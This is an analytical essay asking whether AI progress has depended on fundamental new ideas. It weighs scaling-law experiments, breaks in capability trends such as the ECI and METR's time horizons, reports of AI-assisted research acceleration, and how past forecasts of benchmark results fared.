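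Other evidence is less clear. Researchers have cited a comparison of architectures by Yi Tay and colleagues at Google as evidence that architectures scale differently, but Gundlach's paper cites it as noisy evidence that mixture-of-experts models scale much like dense ones. Data may matter as much as architecture. Ben Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that if developers remove the right examples from a dataset, the error can fall exponentially as the data grows, which is faster than any power law. This would break the trend dramatically without a new architecture or training objective. But Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data for language models helps small training runs and hurts large ones.

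Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether the exponents of today's transformers can still be improved. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents follow from general features of the models and hardly depend on the details. The error from unfinished training falls as the inverse cube root of training time, because of the way the model turns scores into probabilities. The errors from limited width and limited depth are inversely proportional to width and depth. With the best split between model size and data, the total error falls as the inverse sixth root of compute. They checked this against published results for several families of transformers and found a good fit. Liu and Gore think improvements to transformers mostly change the constants, though they accept that a different kind of model might have better exponents.

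Three months later, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that fairly modest changes to a transformer can improve the exponent. They began training with a shallower network and copied its middle layers partway through to make it deeper. They also rescaled the network's internal numbers between groups of layers and added back an earlier layer's output. The combined gain was 1.30× at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 1.55× at 10²⁰. They tested the fitted curve on a model trained with eight times more compute than any in the fit, and the loss was slightly lower than predicted. They project a gain of 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOPs, a typical budget for a modern pretraining run.

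The two papers might be compatible. Liu and Gore's exponents are for large, well-trained models, and a steeper slope between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPs might not continue beyond that range. The improvement in the exponent is also sensitive to tuning. It vanished when Chen and colleagues trained a modified network with the settings that suited a standard transformer, and returned only when they tuned each design separately.

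The table compares how much the gain increases each time the old method's compute rises tenfold, calculated from the published fits or measurements.

| Old and new method | Increase in gain per tenfold compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and modern transformer, text | about 90% | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| LSTM and transformer, speech | about 40% | Droppo and Elibol |
| Early and modern transformer, text | about 10% | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
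| Standard and growing transformer, text | about 9% | Chen and colleagues |

Gundlach's group describes the difference between early and modern transformers as minimal and treats the gain as a constant factor. Chen's group treats a gain of about the same size as evidence of a better exponent. Both readings are reasonable, because Gundlach's group was trying to explain a gap of roughly 290× and Chen's was looking for any improvement at all. But since similar gains can be classified either way, "changes the exponent" is a poor dividing line between fundamental and ordinary advances. The size of the change matters more, and in these experiments the move from LSTMs to transformers brought a much larger gain than anything that followed.

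### How much of the gain came from data

Gundlach's group trained all its models on the same web text, so it could not measure progress in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, studied both model recipes and data. They took a published recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Since losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

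Over the period, better data made training 12× more efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7× more efficient. Together they improved efficiency by about 1.57× per year, or about 15× over six years. That is far less than the 44× we would get by multiplying the two gains, so these gains overlapped too. All the recipes were transformers, and the modest gain from improving them fits the ablation results reasonably well.

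Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a lot, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. If so, the gains from better data might shrink with scale while the transformer's advantage grows, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would overstate the importance of data at the frontier.

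### What the experiments can support

The weakest step in Gundlach's argument is the extrapolation. The experiments stop about four orders of magnitude below 2023 compute, so small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain. When the researchers changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the conclusion about shares is much more robust than the estimated total.

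OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss showed that extrapolating this far can work. But OpenAI was extending the curve of a transformer that it had spent years learning to train, and nobody has run a comparable test on an LSTM. Exponents measured on small models also may not hold for larger ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that exponents varied somewhat between training methods at small scale but were almost identical at large scale.

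The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have tuned transformers intensively for years but published little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach's group tuned the LSTM's learning rate and found that one layer worked better than two, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent. Chen's experience with tuning makes this a serious worry. But the experiments may also have understated the transformer's advantage, because the models read only 128 tokens at a time and transformers are particularly good at using long passages.

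The speech result makes it less likely that the difference in exponents is an artefact of one setup. Absolute exponents are less informative. Gundlach's modern transformer has an exponent of 0.093, while the Chinchilla team found 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer. This gap is larger than the one between the LSTM and the transformer, so comparisons of architectures are useful only when both use the same data and tokenizer.

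Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss some advances. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes it far more useful without lowering its pretraining loss. FlashAttention calculates attention in less time and with less energy, but uses the same number of operations. Epoch AI estimated that training models to reason helps as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. This puts one such advance on the same scale, but only for the benchmarks Epoch AI used.

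Other advances let developers complete training runs that would otherwise have failed. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of much recent work on model design, because training becomes unstable or runs out of memory as models grow. A method that prevents these failures may show almost no gain at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, where training already worked. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the old method may not reach the same loss with any amount of compute, in which case the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

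## Breaks in the trend of AI capability over time and compute

Researchers can also apply the trend test without training any models. They take a record of the best performance in each year, extend the trend, and check whether a new result lies far above it. Such a record can cover abilities that pretraining loss misses, such as writing software. But many things change between one year's best system and the next, so the cause of a break is much harder to find than the cause of a difference between two controlled training runs.

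### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers technologies from bridges to explosives. The researchers wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their trends, as a baseline for what to expect from AI. They measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. If the last record was y₀, the new one is y₁, the trend rose by r units a year and t years passed between the two records, the size of the jump is

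D = (y₁ − y₀)/r − t

In one example, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it was worth more. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new result well outside any plausible continuation. Across 21 case studies and 38 trends, it found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), one of the researchers, adds five that produced robust moderate jumps. Jumps are probably rarer in technology generally, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them.

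Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but it isn't clear that they made explosives more cost-effective. More broadly, 13 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, contained a jump of at least ten years, compared with only two of six trends in how well a product did its job. Neither of those two contained a large jump. A sudden rise on one AI benchmark may likewise be weak evidence that models have become much more useful.

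The size of a jump also depends on the curve we fit to past data. The Great Eastern, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in warship size if we assume exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we assume hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster.

Jumps in performance often don't coincide with new principles. The turbojet, Arthur's example of a radically new technology, caused no ten-year jump when it entered the airspeed records. The only such jump between 1903 and 1976 came from the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, more than a decade after the first jets flew. The first jet-propelled car didn't cause a jump in the land speed record either, but it came just before the record's growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures. Its builders used a familiar material,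 wrought iron, and the jump arguably came mostly from their decision to build so high.

AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none from AlexNet. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 with AlexNet in 2012. At the 2011 rate, AlexNet delivered about four years of progress in one, a jump of roughly three years, though two contests are too few to establish a trend. Ten years is a demanding threshold in a field that moves this fast. Compute for leading AI results grew so quickly after 2012 that somebody who suddenly used 10,000 times as much as anyone else would have been only about four years ahead.

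### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single AI benchmark has a short useful life, because models can go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* put the number at nearly 40. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

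P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time. Because all the tests share one scale, Epoch AI can compare models that took different ones.

On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 150. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The ranking depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

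Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain because scores from before 2023 are rough.

AI Impacts' method would miss this acceleration. A year of 15-point growth equals almost two years of growth at the old rate, but the gains came in small steps over many releases. A ten-year jump would have required a single model to beat the previous record by over 80 points, and only 36 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-6 Astra. A change in slope can therefore transform a field within a few years without any jump.

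### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

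METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In its original report, METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but this estimate relied on only six data points. In January 2026 METR revised the benchmark as Time Horizon 1.1, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the horizons of recent models now double about every three and a half months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a milder acceleration of 40% from October 2024, which implies a doubling time of about five months. The estimates probably differ because they use different versions of the data and different starting dates.

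Globaia gives the full range of METR's measurements as two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. The benchmark is running out of tasks that are long enough. To add more, METR has to find people to spend days on each one. On its website, METR describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

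### Whether progress sped up in 2024

*METR Time Horizons* checks its conclusion against the ECI, and the two measures seem to agree, but the check isn't independent. Both measures include a lot of programming, and companies train their models heavily on programming tasks. If this training raises scores more than it raises general ability, both measures will exaggerate the acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures: the ECI, the time horizons, a combined mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning skill. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It compared the curves by fitting them to early results, predicting the results of the next six months, then adding one more result and repeating the process. This guards against choosing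 curves that match the past closely but predict badly.

For the first three measures, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line was best for WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That may be because companies haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

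Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate. Most of the evidence is also about mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

### Anthropic's and Google's own indices

In 2026 two companies' internal records seemed to support opposite conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method.

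Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible explanation for the reduction is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was.

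According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

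In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") took this as the explanation for the company's recovery.

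Google and Anthropic could both be right about their own progress, since they use different tests and may have gained different amounts from AI assistance. If METR is right about Anthropic, the slope of its capability trend nearly doubled without any sign of a fundamental insight. AI systems that write code and run experiments can increase the rate of ordinary improvements.

### Date, training compute and total spending

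A result above the trend over time may still be on the trend for compute. Suppose an index rises by 8 points with every fourfold increase in training compute, and a company increases compute fourfold each year. The index then rises by 8 points a year. If the company starts increasing compute sixteenfold each year, the index rises by 16 points a year, and its trend line over time becomes twice as steep. The trend line against compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale, stays the same.

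Total spending includes the cost of training, research staff, failed experiments, data and running the finished model. The table compares four hypothetical changes on the three plots, with compute and spending on logarithmic scales.

| What changes | Against date | Against training compute | Against total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company increases all its spending faster and uses the same methods | Break | No break | No break |
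| Chips become cheaper faster, while spending grows as before | Break | No break | Break |
| Models use far more compute to answer each question | Break | Break | Possibly no break |
| A better method arrives just as growth in compute and spending slows | Possibly no break | Break | Break |

The last row is the most important for identifying fundamental insights. If Alexander is right about why new paradigms matter, a straight trend over time may include the effects of several new ideas, each arriving in time to prevent a slowdown.

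Plotting capability against total spending would be useful, but companies don't publish the figures. Plotting it against training compute is also hard, because Epoch AI has little compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, and tests small models less often. As a result, most published claims about breaks concern capability over time, the trend that a change in budget can most easily alter.

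### Breaks without new ideas, and new ideas without breaks

Faster spending can produce a lasting break or a temporary jump. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures discusses the ECI scores of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. By AI Impacts' formula, eight months of progress in two is a jump of six months. Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute for that model. If so, some progress came earlier than it otherwise would have, and later models should fall back towards the old trend. The company had also been behind on the ECI, so part of the jump could be catching up. One model isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

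Better data can also steepen a trend without any change in how models learn, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest this effect can be large, at least for small models.

A changing mix can have the same effect even when no component accelerates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. For example, if one company earns 9 units and grows 3-fold each year while another earns 1 unit and grows 10-fold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

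Benchmark indices have a similar problem when their makers replace old tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two once-standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, as legacy evaluations, and uses newer tests of office work, coding and science. A model could score higher on the new mix because its developer had trained it for those tasks. The ECI reduces the problem by estimating difficulty, but the spacing of its points still depends on statistical assumptions, so a bend in the trend could disappear on a different scale, as with the Great Eastern.

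A new idea can also have little visible effect on the trend, especially while few people use it. The first transformers used little compute, and their advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, so a plot from 2017 would have understated how much the design mattered. An index can also saturate. In the formula above, if a is 1, a model whose capability is five units above the difficulty of the hardest question answers it correctly 99.3% of the time, and a model seven units above does so 99.9% of the time. The second model may be far more capable, but Epoch AI would need thousands of such questions to tell them apart. METR has the same problem measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

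### What a break establishes, and how soon

A robust break in a well-measured trend shows that the relation between one measure and one resource changed, but not that an idea caused the change. To argue that an idea did, researchers have to check the same models against compute and spending, repeat the analysis with the same tests throughout, and preferably train the old and new methods side by side.

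They also have to wait. A large jump can be obvious on the day a model comes out, but a change in slope appears only as results accumulate. Suppose companies set k new records a year and the scores scatter by about s points around the trend. After T years, the standard error of the new slope, a measure of its uncertainty, is roughly

s·√12 / (√k · T^1.5)

Epoch AI's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a scatter of 3 points is plausible. With four records a year, an increase in the rate of improvement from 8 to 15 points a year would exceed twice the standard error after about sixteen months. A 10% increase, from 8 to 8.8 points a year, would take more than five years. Both estimates assume that we know the old trend and the date of the break exactly, so detection should take longer in practice.

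The 2024 acceleration fits this estimate fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break to April 2024, using data that include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released nineteen months later. METR suspected an acceleration in its time horizons by March 2025 but had stronger evidence only in January 2026. Gradual changes may take even longer to detect, since the method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* looks for a single breakpoint, and the paper notes that real accelerations may be more continuous.

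Access to private data can shorten the wait but doesn't remove it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Even with the company's internal records, METR published this conclusion nearly four months after that date and would say only that the crossing was plausible.

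## Forecasts and surveys as a record of what surprised researchers

The surprise test judges a new result against the expectations of informed people rather than a trend line. These people may know things that past scores leave out, and they may doubt that the trend will continue. Christiano could only guess what somebody in 1990 would have said, but researchers have been recording dated forecasts about AI for about a decade, and we can now check some whose dates have passed.

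### Surprise at a result and surprise at a method

A forecaster who gave an event a 2% chance has more reason to be surprised if it happens than one who gave it 40%. One measure of this surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the same formula as a language model's loss on a token.

Suppose R is a result, such as an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils, and M is the method behind it. The rules of probability split the total surprise into two parts:

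−ln P(R and M) = −ln P(R) − ln P(M | R)

Here −ln P(R) is the surprise at the result, and −ln P(M | R) is the surprise at the method once the forecaster knows the result. Suppose Ann gave a gold medal by 2025 a 5% chance, and an 80% chance that a language model would win it if one came. If a language model does win, her surprise is 3.0 at the result and 0.2 at the method, because she expected the method but not such fast progress. Ben gave the medal a 30% chance, but only a 10% chance that a language model would be the winner if one came, so his surprise is 1.2 at the result and 2.3 at the method.

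Ben's kind of surprise tells us more about whether ideas were missing. If the winning method is new, an idea may have been missing, but if it is an old method that Ben had thought inadequate, less was missing than he believed.

Whether a result counts as surprising also depends on whose forecasts we use. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A result that surprises the median expert may be roughly what a sizeable minority expected.

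### Why memory is a poor guide

Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When asked later to recall their answers, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. American courts worry about the same hindsight bias when they judge whether an invention was obvious. In AI, people can also make the opposite error and remember a result as a complete surprise when some had expected it to come a bit later, because the surprise makes a better story.

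Written forecasts avoid most of this but still need careful reading. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked ten predictions from that January five months early. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The forecaster had assumed this prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous. An earlier Planned Obsolescence article compared several kinds of evidence on whether language models had really surprised experts in 2022 and 2023 or the media had only made it seem so, and concluded that most experts had been surprised.

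### The MATH benchmark and the Olympiad

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median was about 13% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure startlingly high. By the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model had scored 50.3%, close to the 2025 forecast three years early. Steinhardt later wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. He started registering his own forecasts as a result.

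The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) and 89 were experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, with the surprise in brackets.

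| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% (2.4) | 21.4% (1.5) |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% (2.6) | 25% (1.4) |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% (1.6) | 43.5% (0.8) |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% (3.8) | 8.6% (2.5) |

Even people who had argued about AI progress for years gave the Olympiad result low odds. In early 2022, Christiano estimated an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, estimated at least 16%.

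The participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies. They thought renewable hydrogen would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually did. So general caution doesn't explain very well why they underestimated AI progress.

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen, which favors such an algorithm. Even so, the result means that a forecaster's surprise is weak evidence that a trend has broken.

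### FrontierMath and the record since 2025

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that he joined the expert panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also expected AI to take until 2030 to reach 97%.

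Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20% when measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so progress looks steadier in log-odds than in percentages.

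FrontierMath shows how much difference this makes. The best score rose from 2% near the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, or 3.5 in log-odds. Nine more months at that rate would have brought it to about 91%, close to the 94% that models reached. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, but the result suggests that much of the surprise in 2026 came from thinking in percentage points.

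Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group that did much better on the same benchmark. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the top score at the end of that year was 40%, which was almost exactly right. They already knew that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record to 24%. They were also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, and the only benchmark they badly underestimated was a cybersecurity one, by 20 points. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026, so whether progress on the benchmark surprised researchers depends on which group we ask.

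The largest recorded miss concerns original mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Late in 2025, the median expert in Murphy's panel still gave AI only a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

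In July 2026 over a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for tools to slow AI development if necessary. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. Good forecasters should guess too high about as often as too low. Someone whose errors keep going the same way is most likely misjudging the speed of progress, so repeated surprise is not good evidence that a new fundamental insight arrived every few months.

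Some forecasts don't fit the general pattern. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts, covering 32 milestones, with what had happened by 2023, and concludes that overall the experts had got the pace "just right". Todd judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the 18 months he considers, since what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18.

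### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come closest to testing directly for a missing idea. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, so he designed puzzles in which memorised knowledge would help little. People find most of them easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In a 2025 talk, Chollet said that base language models had become about 50,000 times larger since 2019, but their score had risen only to about 10%.

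In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much compute. Chollet, who had been one of the best-known sceptics of language models, called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his account, an ordinary language model retrieves and applies stored patterns, which fails when a task is really new. He suspected that o3 instead searched through many chains of written reasoning for one that solved the puzzle. He concluded that more compute would not have let GPT-4 do this, and that further progress depended on new ideas.

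Chollet had no access to o3's design, and he said his explanation of how it worked was speculation. An OpenAI researcher described it more simply, as a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with more of that training than its predecessor, o1. But Chollet's "new idea" predated o3. He had argued for years that the puzzles would need deep learning to guide a search over possible programs, and searching through chains of reasoning is at least related to that. By his own account, the result surprised him, but the method partly fitted his prediction.

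François Chollet didn't conclude that language models were now sufficient. In the "Future of AI" chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he points out that models struggle with altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, and tend to give the standard answer even when it doesn't fit. He argues that developers fix such failures one prompt at a time, which leaves the general weakness in place. He estimates that over 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and supplying better answers.

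ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles in the same format, and o3 scored about 3% on it in May 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

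The first test lasted about five years and the third about eight months. That could mean that companies now find the ideas they need much faster, or that one general method can be adapted to each new kind of task once developers know what it looks like. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Astra's 30-point difference between setups also shows that some of the ability depends on the software around the model, where a new idea would be less dramatic than one in the model itself. Chollet's explanation of o3 concerns grid puzzles, so applying it to games that models solved two years later would be a guess.

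### What experts say is missing

The most cited figure on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. In the report's chapter on AGI, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

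About 67% of the respondents worked in universities, 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students, so this is not a poll of the people building the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably describes a smaller, self-selected group. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. OpenAI had released o1 only six months before the report, and a respondent could have counted its long reasoning as a current approach or as something new.

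Other surveys focus more on when AGI will arrive than on how. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Their equivalent date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, which is hard to reconcile with 2047, since occupations consist of tasks. The difference in wording changed the answer by 69 years, about five times the shift between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT was released between them.

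*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, and allowing for the other 20% moves the even-odds date closer to 2057. The experts also expected that by the end of the year, AI would do software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

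Individual researchers are more specific about what they think is missing. LeCun wants systems that learn an internal model of the world and plan with it, and doubts that a machine can do this by predicting text. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, lists errors such as a program labelling an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper "iPod" sign on it. Sutton objects that language models learn to imitate what people would say, with no goals of their own and no feedback from the world on whether their actions worked. He wants agents that keep learning from experience. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes a milder position, saying in late 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, and that AGI would probably also need one or two breakthroughs on the scale of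 the transformer or AlphaGo.

Hassabis and Sutton would both answer yes to a survey that asked whether AGI needs new ideas. If Hassabis is right, the missing ideas may be about as large as ones the field has already found several times. Meeting Sutton's objection would require companies to change what they train models to do.

### Recorded surprise at methods

Most of the scored forecasts concern P(R), the chance of a result by some date. Tournament questions rarely cover which method will produce the result. But researchers sometimes write down what a method can't do, and these statements work as forecasts of P(M | R), the chance that a given method produces the result if it occurs.

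When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark in 2021, it wrote that scaling was not solving the benchmark and that progress would probably need new algorithms. Google made progress a year later by training a large language model further on mathematical and scientific text, prompting it to write out its steps, sampling many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer. The group could fairly claim to have been half right, because the step-by-step prompting and the voting were both only months old. But these were small techniques, and most of the method relied on the scaling that the group had judged insufficient.

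LeCun made a clearer prediction in a January 2022 interview. He said no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could answer the question correctly. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville suspected language models were the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at generating insights near the limits of human knowledge. He withdrew this objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after models had solved important open problems in mathematics. By then AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament he follows, though he also works with a company that makes one. Todd likewise says he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

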